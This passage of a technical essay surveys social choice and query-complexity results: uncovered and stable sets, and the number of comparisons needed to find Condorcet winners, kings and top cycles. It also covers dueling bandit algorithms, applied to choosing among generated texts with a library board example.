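Another remedy is to require more than a bare majority for a challenger to win. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which no alternative can win 64 percent of the votes against the mean voter's favourite. Banks and colleagues cite an earlier version of the result for voters who prefer points nearer their ideal and whose ideals follow a log-concave density. The normal distribution meets this condition, but an electorate split into distant camps does not.

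### What exists in general

The uncovered set survives on many infinite sets, but its definition needs more care because ties become common. Even with an odd number of voters, one of them may be exactly as far from x as from y. Call an alternative a challenger of x if it beats or ties x, and count x among its own challengers. Duggan (2011), in *Uncovered Sets*, compares five versions of covering that coincide when there are no ties:

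| Version | x covers y if |
|---|---|
| Gillies | x beats y, and everything that beats x also beats y |
| Bordes | x beats y, and every challenger of x is a challenger of y |
| McKelvey | both of the above hold |
| Deep | every challenger of x beats y |
| Shallow | x is a challenger of y, and so is everything that beats x |

The uncovered set depends on which version of covering is used. Duggan gives an example with six alternatives in which the Gillies and Bordes uncovered sets have no alternatives in common. Deep covering is the hardest condition to meet, so it leaves the largest uncovered set. When the number of voters is even, that set can include an alternative that every voter ranks below another. Shallow covering leaves the smallest uncovered set, which can be empty even when there are finitely many alternatives.

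Two assumptions guarantee that at least one alternative is uncovered under the Gillies, McKelvey and deep versions. The challengers of each alternative must form a closed set, so that if challengers of x converge to some alternative, it is also a challenger of x. For at least one alternative, that set must also be compact. Banks and colleagues prove this for the McKelvey version. Bordes, Le Breton and Salles (1992), in *Gillies and Miller's Subrelations of a Relation over an Infinite Set*, had assumed that the whole set of alternatives was compact, which excludes the unbounded plane. The newer condition allows the plane, because any given x beats all points far enough away.

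The whole numbers fail this test under every notion of distance. The challengers of each number are that number and all larger ones, so each number's set contains the next number's set. If all these sets were closed and one were compact, some number would belong to all of them, but no number does.

A group may also want a reason for rejecting each loser. On a finite list, every covered alternative is covered by some uncovered one. On an infinite list, each covering alternative might itself be covered, without end. Banks and colleagues use stronger assumptions to rule this out for McKelvey's version. Every alternative must have a compact set of challengers, and those sets must not shrink abruptly: if y challenges x, any slight variation of x must have a challenger close to y. The uncovered set is then externally stable, which means that every alternative outside it is covered by some member.

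John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern define a stable set as one in which no member beats another and every outsider loses to some member. In a tournament, where nothing ties, the only possible stable set is a Condorcet winner by itself. With ties, a stable set can have several members. Feld, Grofman and colleagues show that three voters in the plane have exactly one stable set, the three points where the yolk touches the sides of the triangle. For the library board, these points are 4 hours and $3, 3 hours and $4, and 4.6 hours and $4.80.

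Each of the infinitely many other proposals loses to one of these three, even though majorities cycle through the whole plane. The side between voters 1 and 2 has length 4, and its point lies 1 from voter 1 and 3 from voter 2. The point between voters 1 and 3 lies 1 from voter 1 and 2 from voter 3, and the point between voters 2 and 3 lies 3 from voter 2 and 2 from voter 3. A rival proposal may lie within 1 of voter 1, within 3 of voter 2, or within 2 of voter 3, but it cannot meet two of these conditions. The two distances add up to exactly the length of the side between those voters, so only the point already chosen on that side meets both. The rival therefore fails the conditions for at least two voters, and both prefer the point on the side between them.

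No comparable theorem covers infinite sets in general. *Characterizing von Neumann-Morgenstern Stable Sets in Infinite Sets* (Andrikopoulos and Sampanis, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions on the order, the unbeaten alternatives exist and form a stable set exactly when some compact topology (a notion of closeness more general than a distance) makes the preference relation suitably closed and continuous. The theorem also assumes consistency, which excludes every cycle of strict preferences, so it does not cover the library board's stable set.

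The results for lotteries are also incomplete. Banks and colleagues report existence proofs for two vote-maximising parties when voters form a continuum, but describe the problem as unsolved for finite electorates. Duggan still listed the general question as open in 2011.

### Are texts points in a space?

Applying these theorems to generated responses requires a distance between texts. The obvious choice is edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Different texts are then at least 1 apart, so a sequence of texts can converge to a text only by eventually repeating it. Every preference, however erratic, is therefore continuous, and only finite sets are compact, so the theorems apply but give nothing beyond the finite case.

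Language models can provide a richer measure of distance by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects near each other. But "the library will open on Sundays" and "the library will not open on Sundays" share a subject and nearly all their words, and a voter who loves one may hate the other. If an embedding places these two statements close together, its distances are a poor guide to how people will vote.

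Suppose that reports have no length limit and that the embedding averages over words. If we attach each of the two sentences to the same report on the library's history, the two versions become arbitrarily close as the report gets longer. Compactness then requires a limit point that both versions approach. Suppose also that, however long the report, a voter ranks the "will" version above a text z, z above a text w, and w above the "will not" version. If her preferences were continuous, the limit would have to be at least as good as z and no better than w, although she prefers z to w. So her preferences can't be continuous on a compact space built from such an embedding.

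One could instead define distance by votes, so that two texts are close if they receive nearly the same share of the vote against every third text. Paraphrases would then usually be close, the two sentences about Sundays would be far apart, and majority margins would be continuous by definition. Only compactness would remain in doubt. Here it means roughly that, for any chosen tolerance, some finite list of texts includes a close enough match for every possible text. That seems plausible for many practical questions, where people hold a limited number of positions, but measuring this distance requires the votes that sampling is meant to avoid collecting.

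Whether a finite sample can stand in for an infinite set also depends on how close the sample comes to the points it omits. Duggan shows that in a compact space with closed majority preferences, uncovered sets computed on finer and finer grids can't converge to anything deeply covered. The result holds because every omitted point eventually has a close neighbour on the grid. Draws from a language model don't guarantee such neighbours, because they cluster and may leave whole regions empty.

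A length limit settles existence by making the list finite, but it helps much less with searching. If the whole numbers are cut off at 10<sup>100</sup>, the largest becomes the Condorcet winner. But if one draws 300 of them uniformly at random and keeps the best, every voter still prefers, on average, about 3 × 10<sup>97</sup> others to it.

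## How many exact comparisons a winner costs

Suppose, as the easiest case for finding a winner, that there is a finite list of n alternatives and that each comparison of a pair returns the true majority verdict. There is no noise, so we only need to count the pairs compared.

### Knockout, then check

Finding a Condorcet winner among n alternatives, or establishing that there is none, takes far fewer comparisons than there are pairs. The first stage is a knockout tournament, which takes n − 1 comparisons because every alternative except the champion loses exactly once. An alternative that has lost can't be a Condorcet winner, so the champion is the only remaining candidate. The second stage compares the champion with every alternative it hasn't yet faced. If it wins every comparison, it is the Condorcet winner; otherwise there is none.

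In a balanced knockout, the champion has already met one opponent per round, except perhaps for a bye in the first, so it has met at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ opponents (the brackets mean rounding down). The second stage therefore needs at most n − 1 − ⌊log₂ n⌋ comparisons, and the total is at most 2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2. That is 26 of the 120 pairs for 16 texts, and 2,036 of 523,776 for 1,024 texts. Balance reduces the total only slightly. If texts instead face the current champion one at a time, the last to enter may become champion after a single comparison, and the total for 16 texts can reach 29.

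No method has a better worst case. Balasubramanian, Raman and Srinivasaragavan proved this in 1997, and Procaccia (2008) rediscovered it in *A note on the query complexity of the Condorcet winner problem*. Dey (2018) recounts this history in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*. One can prove the result by imagining an adversary who makes up answers as the questions arrive, trying to be as unhelpful as possible while keeping the answers consistent with some tournament. By McGarvey's theorem, some electorate would give exactly those answers.

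A win is a knockout if the loser had not lost before. The adversary lets an unbeaten alternative win against a beaten one, and between two unbeaten alternatives it lets the one with fewer knockouts win. As long as two alternatives are unbeaten, either could still be the Condorcet winner, so the procedure needs n − 1 knockouts to leave only one unbeaten.

We now give each unbeaten alternative the weight 2<sup>w</sup>, where w is its number of knockouts. The weights add up to n at the start and never to more, because in each knockout the winner's weight, which is no larger than the loser's, doubles while the loser's disappears. The last unbeaten alternative therefore has at most ⌊log₂ n⌋ knockouts. It still has to face every alternative it didn't knock out, and the adversary can make it lose the last of those contests. That adds at least n − 1 − ⌊log₂ n⌋ comparisons, as many as the second stage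 above.

### The price of a whole winning set

Even when no Condorcet winner exists, the champion of the knockout belongs to the top cycle. Every eliminated text lost to one that went further, so a chain of wins leads from the champion to every other text. This guarantee is modest, since in a knockout among 16 generated answers the champion may beat only the four opponents it met and lose to the other 11.

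Dey proves that any algorithm that finds all the winners, whether defined as the Copeland set or the Slater set, must compare every pair in the worst case. The same holds for the Markov set, which contains the alternatives that hold the title most often when the current holder keeps facing randomly drawn challengers. For the top cycle, the uncovered set, the Banks set and the bipartisan set, an algorithm must compare at least a constant fraction of all pairs in the worst case.

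The argument for the top cycle is the simplest. The adversary splits 16 texts into two groups of eight, A and B. Within each group, the first text beats the second, the second beats the third, and so on, and the last beats the first. Whenever the algorithm compares a text from A with one from B, the adversary answers that the text from A wins.

There are 64 such pairs. If A wins all of them, the top cycle is A. If even one text in B beats one in A, chains of wins run from B into A and around both circles, so the top cycle contains all 16 texts. Suppose the algorithm stops with one of the 64 pairs not yet compared. If it answers "A", the adversary declares that the text from B won that comparison, and if it answers anything else, that the text from A won, so the algorithm is wrong either way. With n texts, the algorithm therefore needs at least n²/4 comparisons, which is just over half of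 all pairs, or 262,144 for 1,024 texts.

For the Copeland set, Dey uses a tournament in which every text has the same number of wins. With 15 texts in a circle, for example, each beats the next seven, so all are Copeland winners. If any one result is reversed, so that v beats u instead of losing to it, v has eight wins and is the only Copeland winner. An algorithm that skips any of the 105 pairs can't tell whether that pair was reversed. The same reversal removes u from the Slater set, because u now beats only six of the other 14 texts and a Slater winner must beat at least half. Otherwise, moving it from the top of its ranking to the bottom would make the ranking agree with more majorities.

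Randomisation doesn't avoid this. If the one upset between A and B is equally likely to be at any of the 64 pairs, an algorithm that checks six of them finds it less than one time in ten. Arora and Kumar (2026), in *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, credit Maiti and Dey with the proof that finding any of the seven sets requires order n² comparisons (some fixed multiple of n²), even for randomised algorithms. They also report that finding a single Copeland winner takes as many.

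In the example with two groups, an algorithm could safely return any text from A after very few comparisons, because A belongs to the top cycle in both cases. It needs 64 comparisons only to decide whether B belongs too, which a library board that wants one decent answer doesn't need to know.

### When the top cycle is small

Finding a winner takes fewer comparisons if we know that the top cycle is small, with at most k members. A member can lose only to other members, so it loses at most k − 1 times, and any text with k or more losses is not in the top cycle. Among any 2k texts, the average number of losses is k − 1/2, so at least one text has k or more.

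Dey's algorithm divides the list into groups of 2k, compares all pairs within each group, deletes a text with k losses from each, refills the groups and repeats. The comparisons are easier to count in a version with a single group. This version compares all pairs among the first 2k texts, then repeatedly removes a text with k losses and compares the next text on the list with the 2k − 1 that remain, until every text has entered. This takes (2k − 1)(n − k) comparisons. The last 2k texts then include the whole top cycle, and all their results against one another are known. The other rules depend only on contests inside the top cycle, so finding their winners takes no more comparisons.

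| Largest possible top cycle, k | Comparisons for 1,024 texts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 3 | 5,105 |
| 10 | 19,266 |
| 100 | 183,876 |
| 512 | 523,776 (all pairs) |

Dey states a larger bound, of order nk + n log n / |log(1 − 1/k)|, which is about nk log n for large k. The extra factor of log n appears because the proof counts n comparisons for every round, even though the list keeps shrinking.

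A procedure that doesn't know k in advance can guess and check. It runs the method with k = 1 and compares the set it finds with every text outside it. If the set beats them all, it is the top cycle, whatever the guess was. If not, the procedure doubles k and starts again. The total number of comparisons is at most a constant times n times the true size of the top cycle. For k = 1, this is the knockout and check.

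Whether this method saves work depends on the voters. In Seedig's survey of real elections, the top cycle very rarely had more than three members, and with a top cycle that small, 1,024 texts would be manageable. In the random tournaments of Saile and Suksompong, the top cycle soon grows to include every alternative, so the method saves no work.

### Kings

A king, or member of the uncovered set, is an alternative that, for every other alternative, either beats it or beats something that beats it. H. G. Landau introduced the idea in 1953 to study dominance among chickens, as Ismaili Alaoui, Lachish and Mande (2026) recall in *A King for Almost Everyone*. Every tournament has a king, because every Copeland winner is one.

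Looking for a Copeland winner is an expensive way to find a king, however. A random procedure does much better:

1. Pick a text at random and compare it with all the others on the list.
2. Keep only the texts that beat it.
3. Repeat with the shorter list until a pick beats everything that is left.

The last pick beat every earlier pick, since otherwise it would have left the list. Every discarded text lost to one of the picks, so the last pick reaches every other text in at most two steps. The answer is therefore always right, and only the number of comparisons is random. An average text loses to half of the others, so each round halves the list on average, and the expected total is below 2n comparisons. *Randomized and quantum query complexities of finding a king in a tournament* (Mande, Paraashar and Saurabh, 2023) came within a factor of log log n of the linear lower bound. A similar elimination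 in *On the communication complexity of finding a king in a tournament* (2024) removed that factor, so the number of comparisons a randomised method needs is of order n.

If the procedure is deterministic, the adversary knows which text comes next and can make it lose to nearly everything, so the list shrinks by one per round. The procedure can avoid this by first comparing all pairs in a batch of √n texts and picking the one with the most wins, which beats at least about half the batch. Each round then takes about 1.5n comparisons and removes about √n/2 texts, so there are at most about 2√n rounds and the total is of order n<sup>3/2</sup>.

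Shen, Sheng and Wu reached that order in 2003 and proved that no deterministic algorithm can do better than order n<sup>4/3</sup>. For 1,024 texts, the upper bound is about 33,000 comparisons and the lower bound about 10,000, before multiplying by constants. According to Ismaili Alaoui and colleagues, no one has improved either bound since.

Their November 2026 result concerns texts that reach almost all others. An earlier method by Biswas and colleagues illustrates the idea. It arranges 1,000 texts in 100 blocks of ten, each with a representative that beats the other nine. Finding one such block takes at most 190 comparisons, because among any 20 texts at least one beats nine others. The method then compares all 4,950 pairs of representatives. One representative beats at least half of the rest, so it reaches half of all the texts in two steps. The whole procedure takes about 24,000 of the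 499,500 possible comparisons.

Ismaili Alaoui and colleagues raise the guarantee from half to any fixed share below 100 percent, still with order n<sup>4/3</sup> comparisons, which is the best possible. Their algorithm needs only two batches of questions, which is useful for anyone running a poll. But the proof relies on a version of Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which tends to produce astronomically large constants, so the result establishes a growth rate but not yet a practical method.

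*Hardness of Finding Kings and Strong Kings* (Ismaili Alaoui and Mande, 2025) describes a very weak king. Suppose x beats only u, and u beats all 14 other texts. Then x is a king, although it loses 14 of its 15 contests. The random procedure returns x only if it picks u first, which has a one in 16 chance.

A strong king has to meet a stricter condition. For every text that beats it, it must have more two-step paths to that text than that text has back to it. Arora and Kumar show that this is equivalent to no text that beats it having more wins. The condition excludes x, but it depends on win counts again, and Ismaili Alaoui and Mande prove that finding a strong king takes order n² comparisons, even for randomized algorithms.

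A similar limit applies to finding several kings. *From Donkeys to Kings in Tournaments* shows that a randomised algorithm can find up to three with order n comparisons, while four or more require order n². The jump is less surprising given that, without a Condorcet winner, every king loses to some texts, and a king among those texts is also a king of the whole list. Applying this twice from any king always gives three different kings, but a fourth may not exist.

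Finding a king also takes fewer comparisons than testing whether a text proposed by somebody else is one. Suppose the proposed text x loses to the texts in A and beats those in B. Then x is a king only if every text in A loses to some text in B. The adversary can let each text in A win until only one of its contests with B is left, so the test may need to compare every pair between the two groups. The random procedure avoids this because it chooses its own candidate and collects the evidence as it goes.

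Quantum algorithms would change how these problems rank by the number of queries they need. Arora and Kumar show that finding a Condorcet winner would take about √n queries and finding the top cycle about n, up to logarithmic factors, while finding the full Copeland set would still take order n². These reductions require querying many comparisons in superposition, which is not possible with a committee of voters.

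### Why linear is still too much

For a hundred texts, a cost of 2n is a bargain. For 10<sup>100</sup> texts, it is 2 × 10<sup>100</sup> majority votes.

After any finite number of comparisons on an infinite list, some text z has not been compared with any other. The answers so far are consistent with z beating every other text, which would make it the only king and the only winner under every rule discussed here. They are also consistent with z losing to every other text.

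Randomizing the procedure doesn't help either. Suppose one text out of N beats all the others, and it is equally likely to be any of them. A procedure that makes q comparisons sees at most 2q texts, so the chance that the winner is among them is at most 2q/N. With a million comparisons and 10<sup>100</sup> texts, that is 2 in 10<sup>94</sup>. For a fixed number of comparisons, the chance goes to zero as N grows.

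The library board could choose among infinitely many Sunday hours only because single-peaked preferences determined how each member would vote, even on hours nobody had mentioned. Exact comparisons alone provide no such information about texts that were not compared.

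## Noisy comparisons over a finite list

When each answer comes from one random voter, the knockout and check has to repeat every comparison many times. With 16 texts, it compares 26 pairs. If every majority margin is at least 0.1, 313 answers per pair, or about 8,100 in total, are enough to keep the overall risk of error below 5 percent. Comparing all 120 pairs just as reliably takes about 47,000 answers.

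This method needs a lower limit on the margins, which nobody knows before the poll. Dueling bandit algorithms don't need one because they use the answers so far to choose which pair to ask about next.

### Regret and identification

In a dueling bandit whose K arms are the texts on the list, the learner's goal can be identification or low regret.

In identification, the learner decides when to stop and then names a winner, which must be correct with probability at least 1 − δ. Identification is judged only by the number of comparisons, while regret also depends on how good the compared texts are. Busa-Fekete and colleagues define the regret of a comparison as the average of the margins by which the Condorcet winner beats the two texts. In the earlier election with 21 voters, C beats D by a margin of 1/6 and B by 1/42. The regret is therefore about 0.095 for comparing B with D, about 0.012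 for comparing C with B, and zero for comparing C with itself. To keep total regret low over T rounds, the learner has to settle on C early and then keep comparing it with itself.

Regret is a suitable measure for a search engine that tests rankings on its own users, because bad rankings hurt those users. Identification is the better goal for a library board that polls people before adopting a single text.

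The two kinds of bound are closely related, however. A learner that knows T can identify the winner with an error probability of 1/T and then choose it until the end. A wrong choice adds at most 1 to the regret per round for at most T rounds, so the possibility of error adds at most 1 to the expected regret. Finding the winner of a pair with margin Δ takes on the order of log(1/δ)/Δ² answers, where δ is the error probability, and setting δ = 1/T turns the logarithm into log T. This is why nearly every regret bound contains log T.

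### When the margins follow a ranking

The number of comparisons needed grows almost linearly with K if the texts have an underlying ranking and the margins satisfy two conditions. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Orlitsky and colleagues, 2017) assumes both conditions for any texts x, y and z ranked in that order. Strong stochastic transitivity requires x's margin over z to be at least the larger of x's margin over y and y's margin over z. The stochastic triangle inequality requires it to be at most their sum. If x beats y by 0.1 and y beats z by 0.15, x must beat z by between 0.15 and 0.25.

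Under these assumptions, on the order of K log(1/δ)/ε² comparisons are enough to find a text that loses to the top-ranked one by a margin of at most ε. The algorithm runs a knockout tournament. In each round, it pairs the remaining texts at random and compares each pair repeatedly until one text is clearly ahead or the pair reaches its comparison limit.

In each round, only the contest involving the best remaining text matters. If that text loses to one that is almost as good, little is lost, because strong stochastic transitivity ensures that the best text in the next round is at least as close to it as the winner is. The triangle inequality then lets us add up the small losses from all rounds. Falahatgar and colleagues choose tolerances for the rounds that add up to at most ε. Later rounds need more answers per pair, but they have so few pairs that the total number of answers stays proportional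 to K.

The constant is large. With 16 texts, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the limits add up to about 570,000 comparisons, enough for nearly 4,800 answers on each of the 120 pairs. The algorithm stops early on lopsided pairs, but it is still a poor choice for a list this short. With 1,024 texts, the same calculation gives 126 answers per pair, which is too few to detect a margin of 0.05 by comparing every pair, so the knockout starts to be the better choice.

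I doubt that generated texts satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose draft a proposes longer weekday hours at the library, while b and c both propose Sunday opening, and c is a clumsy version of b. Of 100 voters, 50 rank them a, b, c; 30 rank them b, c, a; 10 rank them b, a, c; 9 rank them c, b, a; and one ranks them c, a, b. Then a beats b by 51 to 49, b beats c by 90 to 10, and a beats c by 60 to 40. The majority ranking is a, b, c, but strong stochastic transitivity would require a to beat c by at least 90 to 10. The condition fails because 39 voters prefer both Sunday drafts, even the clumsy one, to a.

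If the probabilities are unrestricted, a text's results against most rivals can't be used to predict its result against the next one. Falahatgar and colleagues cite proofs that selecting the best text then takes on the order of K² comparisons, for definitions of "best" such as the Copeland winner. Selection takes that many comparisons even without noise.

### Condorcet and Copeland winners

If a Condorcet winner exists, one confirmed defeat is enough to reject any other text. Several algorithms then achieve regret of order K log T without assuming anything else about the ranking.

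Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2016), in *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem*, give an example that shows how much an algorithm's conclusion can depend on assuming that a Condorcet winner exists. Arm 1 beats arms 2, 3 and 4 by 60 to 40 each, while those three beat one another in a circle by 90 to 10. An algorithm that makes this assumption can confirm that each of arms 2, 3 and 4 loses to another of the three, and conclude that arm 1 is the winner. This takes few answers, because a 90 to 10 split needs about a sixteenth as many to settle as a 60 to 40 split. But the same evidence is consistent with arm 1 losing to all three, in which case there is no Condorcet winner and the algorithm has named the worst arm.

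Voters who each rank the options couldn't produce a circle with majorities this large. They can produce one with two-thirds majorities, and the shortcut would then still need only a little over a third as many answers per contest.

Copeland winners always exist, but early algorithms for finding them compared every pair and had regret of order K² log T. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) improved on this in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*. They measure regret by how far the Copeland scores of the two compared arms fall below the highest Copeland score.

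The paper's first algorithm, Copeland Confidence Bound, keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every vote share. It picks an arm that could still be a Copeland winner if it won all its unsettled contests, then compares it with an opponent likely to show that it isn't one. For each arm, it also keeps a shortlist of opponents that earlier comparisons showed, with high confidence, to beat that arm. If the Copeland winner loses three contests, four confirmed defeats are enough to reject any other arm, even on a list of 1,000. The regret is of order K² + K log T, provided that there are few Copeland winners and that each loses few contests.

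The K² term no longer grows with time, but it can still dominate. Zoghi and colleagues mention that Bing ran 200 experiments at once. With 200 arms, the natural logarithm of T doesn't reach K until T is about 10<sup>87</sup>.

The second algorithm, Scalable Copeland Bandits, removes this term. To estimate an arm's Copeland score, it draws a random opponent, compares the two until the winner is clear, and records a win or a loss. Each record is a noisy observation of the score, so an ordinary bandit algorithm can eliminate the low scorers. This reduces the regret to order K log K log T. But the algorithm may use many comparisons on two poor arms that are almost tied, and near-ties would be common in a list full of paraphrases.

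Komiyama and colleagues worked out the lowest regret that any consistently good algorithm can achieve as T grows. To be confident that an arm is a Copeland winner, the learner must rule out every set of reversed results that would put another arm ahead. The chance of being misled by such a set falls exponentially with the number of comparisons on its pairs, weighted by how lopsided each pair is. This weighted count resembles the weighted margin of victory, except that the learner can raise the weights by asking more voters. The learner also needs to find only one of the Copeland winners.

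For sets of 16 arms from a Microsoft search dataset, the lowest possible coefficient of log T is about 670 on average. An efficient algorithm by Komiyama and colleagues has a proven coefficient of about 730, compared with 880,000 for Copeland Confidence Bound. The algorithms differ much less in practice. In one of their experiments on ranking search results, the new algorithm's regret was less than a third of the other algorithms'.

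Double Thompson Sampling chooses arms by sampling from its current probability distribution over the vote shares. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (2016) bounds the method's regret at order K² log T for general Copeland problems, and at order K log T + K² log log T when a Condorcet winner exists and in most practical Copeland problems.

Bengs, Haddenhorst and Hüllermeier (2023) prove in *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* that identifying a Copeland winner can require on the order of K² log(1/δ)/Δ² comparisons when all margins are only slightly larger than Δ. In their worst cases, a Copeland winner beats only about half of the other arms, as in the earlier circle of 15 texts. This is consistent with the bounds of Zoghi and colleagues, which assume that the winner loses few contests. If the majority preferences are transitive, a modified version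 of Bengs and colleagues' algorithm needs only on the order of K log K comparisons in the worst case.

### The top cycle, the uncovered set and the Banks set

*Dueling Bandits* (Ramamohan, Rajkumar and Agarwal, 2016) extends the approach to three other tournament solutions with a family of algorithms called UCB-TS (for "upper confidence bound" and "tournament solution").

Regret first had to be defined for a set of winners. Comparing two winners incurs no regret. For the top cycle, the regret of an arm outside the set is the largest margin by which a member beats it. For the uncovered set, this maximum includes only members that cover the arm. For the Banks set, it includes only the top arms of maximal cycle-free groups that contain the arm.

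In the earlier committee that ranks four drafts, d is the only draft outside the uncovered set and the Banks set. Everyone prefers c to d, so choosing d gives a regret of 1/2 under either rule. Under the top cycle, choosing d gives no regret, because that set contains all four drafts. Even a learner that picked drafts at random would then have no regret, so low regret is less informative when the winning set excludes few options.

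All the UCB-TS algorithms follow the same steps:

1. For each ordered pair, record i's share of wins against j and add √(α ln t / N), where t is the round, N is the number of comparisons of the pair, and α is a constant above 1/2. The result, U<sub>ij</sub>, is an upper estimate of i's true vote share. For a pair not yet compared, set it to 1.
2. If U<sub>ij</sub> is below 1/2, treat j as the winner of that pair. If both U<sub>ij</sub> and U<sub>ji</sub> are at least 1/2, treat the pair as unsettled.
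3. Choose a candidate that could be a winner under the rule if unsettled pairs went its way.
4. Compare it on a pair that could show otherwise. If the available results already establish it as a winner, choose it for both places.

The choice of tournament solution affects only the last two steps. For the top cycle, the algorithm finds a smallest set whose members could all still beat every outsider, and picks a candidate from it. It then compares the candidate with the unsettled rival that has the best chance of beating it. For the uncovered set, the algorithm adds the number of arms each arm might reach directly to the number of two-step paths it might have, and picks the arm with the highest total. It stops testing that arm once the arm certainly reaches every other arm in at most two steps.

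For the Banks set, the algorithm starts with any arm and keeps adding an arm that might beat all those already chosen, until none is left. If every result within this chain is settled, the last arm added is a Banks winner. Otherwise, the algorithm compares the pair in the chain whose later arm is most likely to lose to the earlier one.

The regret proof uses the fact that the estimates U<sub>ij</sub> and U<sub>ji</sub> add up to 1 + 2√(α ln t / N). Unless both arms are winners, the algorithm compares two different arms only while this sum is at least 1 + Δ, where Δ is the margin between them. It can therefore compare such a pair at most about 4α ln T/Δ² times. For α = 1, a margin of 0.1 and a million rounds, that is about 5,500 times. There may be order K² such pairs, so the worst-case regret is of order K² log T.

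The bound also includes an initial period during which the estimates may be unreliable. For 16 arms and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 15,360 rounds when α = 1. But Ramamohan and colleagues used α = 0.51 in their experiments. With that value, the formula gives about 10<sup>271</sup> rounds, so the theorem provides no useful guarantee for the runs they report.

Those experiments used three tournaments without a Condorcet winner: the 13-arm example with disjoint Banks and Copeland sets, match records of eight professional tennis players, and 16 arms from Microsoft search data. The new algorithms generally had lower regret than four existing ones, averaged over ten runs. But the main results test each tournament solution on only one dataset, and the existing algorithms were designed to find other kinds of winner. The NIPS reviews of *Dueling Bandits* (2016) also point out that every experiment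 had fewer than 20 arms, and that the hard part of such problems is reducing regret from K² log T to K log T.

Ramamohan and colleagues leave open whether the K² factor is necessary. It isn't for the top cycle, at least if T is known, because a knockout finds a member in only K − 1 contests. If the learner continues each contest until the chance of error is below 1/(KT), the regret is of order K log(KT)/Δ², where Δ is now the smallest margin. The random procedure for finding a king gives a similar result for the uncovered set, with fewer than 2K contests on average. Neither argument applies to the Banks set.

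### Identifying a Condorcet winner

If a Condorcet winner exists, the obvious way to confirm it is to compare it with each rival until the majority is clear. Saad and colleagues write the number of comparisons this takes as H<sub>cw</sub>(δ), which is log(1/δ) times the sum of 1/Δ² over all rivals, where Δ is the winner's margin over each one. In 2024, Maiti, Boczar and colleagues gave an algorithm that achieves this number up to constants and smaller factors.

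The sum is very sensitive to near-ties. If a text beats 99 rivals by 0.1, each rival contributes 100 and the sum is 9,900. One more rival that it beats by only 0.01, such as a close paraphrase, adds 10,000, bringing the sum to 19,900, more than double. With δ = 0.05, this means about 60,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors.

Some of these contests may be unnecessary, since each rival has to lose only once. In the library example, draft a beats c by 0.1, which contributes 100 to the sum. But b beats c by 0.4, so confirming that c loses to b contributes only 6.25. Draft b still has to be compared with a, because it loses only to a, by a margin of 0.01.

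In 2021, Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier proved a lower bound that counts only each rival's heaviest defeat. Even a learner given every rival's strongest opponent in advance would need a number of comparisons of order log(1/δ) times the sum of the inverse squares of these defeats' margins. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the Condorcet winner is every rival's strongest opponent, and the bound matches H<sub>cw</sub>(δ). Without that condition, the bound can be much smaller than H<sub>cw</sub>(δ).

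The hard part is finding the strong opponents. Karnin (2016), in *Verification Based Solution for Structured MAB Problems*, separates this search from the final check. The algorithm first proposes a winner and a strong opponent for each rival with only moderate confidence, then verifies the proposal with high confidence, and starts again if the check fails. Only the check has to become stricter as δ shrinks, so for very small δ, finding the winner takes about as many comparisons on average as verifying it.

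That result is less helpful when the list is long. The search needs on the order of K² comparisons or more, regardless of δ. Reducing δ from 5 percent to one in a million raises log(1/δ) only from 3 to 14, so for 1,000 texts the search is likely to need far more comparisons than the check.

Saad and colleagues work out how to balance the comparisons needed to find a rival's defeat against those needed to certify it. Suppose a rival loses by at least g to s of the K texts. A random opponent is one of these with probability roughly s/K, so finding one takes about K/s tries of order 1/g² comparisons each, or order K/(sg²) in total. Certifying the defeat then takes order log(1/δ)/g² more. The largest defeat needs the fewest comparisons to certify, but only one text may beat the rival by that much. A smaller defeat is easier to find if more texts beat the rival by that margin. The full formula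 also includes one exploration term multiplied by log(1/δ), for the rival whose defeat is hardest to find.

Suppose 51 percent of voters rank a divisive text first and the other 49 percent rank it last. This text is the Condorcet winner, with a margin of 0.01 over every other text. The other 100 texts form ten groups of ten, arranged in a circle so that each group beats the next by 70 to 30.

| Cost for δ = 0.05 | Calculation | Result |
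|---|---|---|
| Settle all the winner's contests | 100 × 10,000 × 3 | 3,000,000 |
| Explore for a defeat of each rival | 100 × 101/(10 × 0.04) | 25,000 |
| Extra exploration for the hardest rival | 3 × 101/(10 × 0.04) | 760 |
| Certify a defeat of each rival | 100 × 25 × 3 | 7,500 |

Rejecting the rivals takes about 33,000 comparisons, roughly a ninetieth of the number needed to confirm the winner directly. These figures show only how the number of comparisons scales. They omit further factors in the proof, including the sixth power of a logarithm, and the sixth power of ln 100 is about 9,500.

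In each round, the algorithm drops an eighth of the remaining texts. A text's score has two parts. The first is its estimated margin against the strongest opponent found so far, counted only if the text loses to that opponent. The second is a margin that falls between the bottom eighth and the bottom quarter of its results against the remaining texts. The second part protects a Condorcet winner that has one near-tie but beats most rivals clearly.

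The algorithm stops if it can confirm that the last remaining text beats all the others, or if the scores of the texts it dropped were low enough to rule them out. If neither check succeeds, it doubles its budget and starts again, so it doesn't require the margins as input.

Saad and colleagues also prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better on the hardest arrangements of the same margins. They construct these by rearranging the results so that a learner can't tell where the useful defeats are. Their lower bound is on the number of comparisons that an algorithm exceeds with probability at least δ. When δ is very small, this number can be up to K times the average, so Karnin's lower average-case bound doesn't contradict it. The higher bound is the relevant one for a board with a fixed budget.

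In simulations with 64 arms, the new algorithm needed fewer comparisons than the one by Maiti and colleagues. Karnin's method sometimes did about as well at that size, but the number of comparisons it needed grew much faster as the number of arms rose from 100 to 900. Saad and colleagues replaced the theoretical constants with smaller ones to make the methods practical, and they generated the margins artificially. The simulations therefore support the predicted growth in comparisons more than any specific number of them.

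All these algorithms assume that a Condorcet winner exists. If the divisive text's support fell from 51 to 49 percent, it would lose every contest, but the defeats among the others would not change. Sampling noise may also produce a cycle in a poll when the true majorities have a winner. *Ranking-and-Selection with Multiple Correct Answers and Non-Answerable Estimates* (2026) uses finding the Condorcet winner as an example of a problem where the current estimates may give no valid answer.

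### When the list keeps growing

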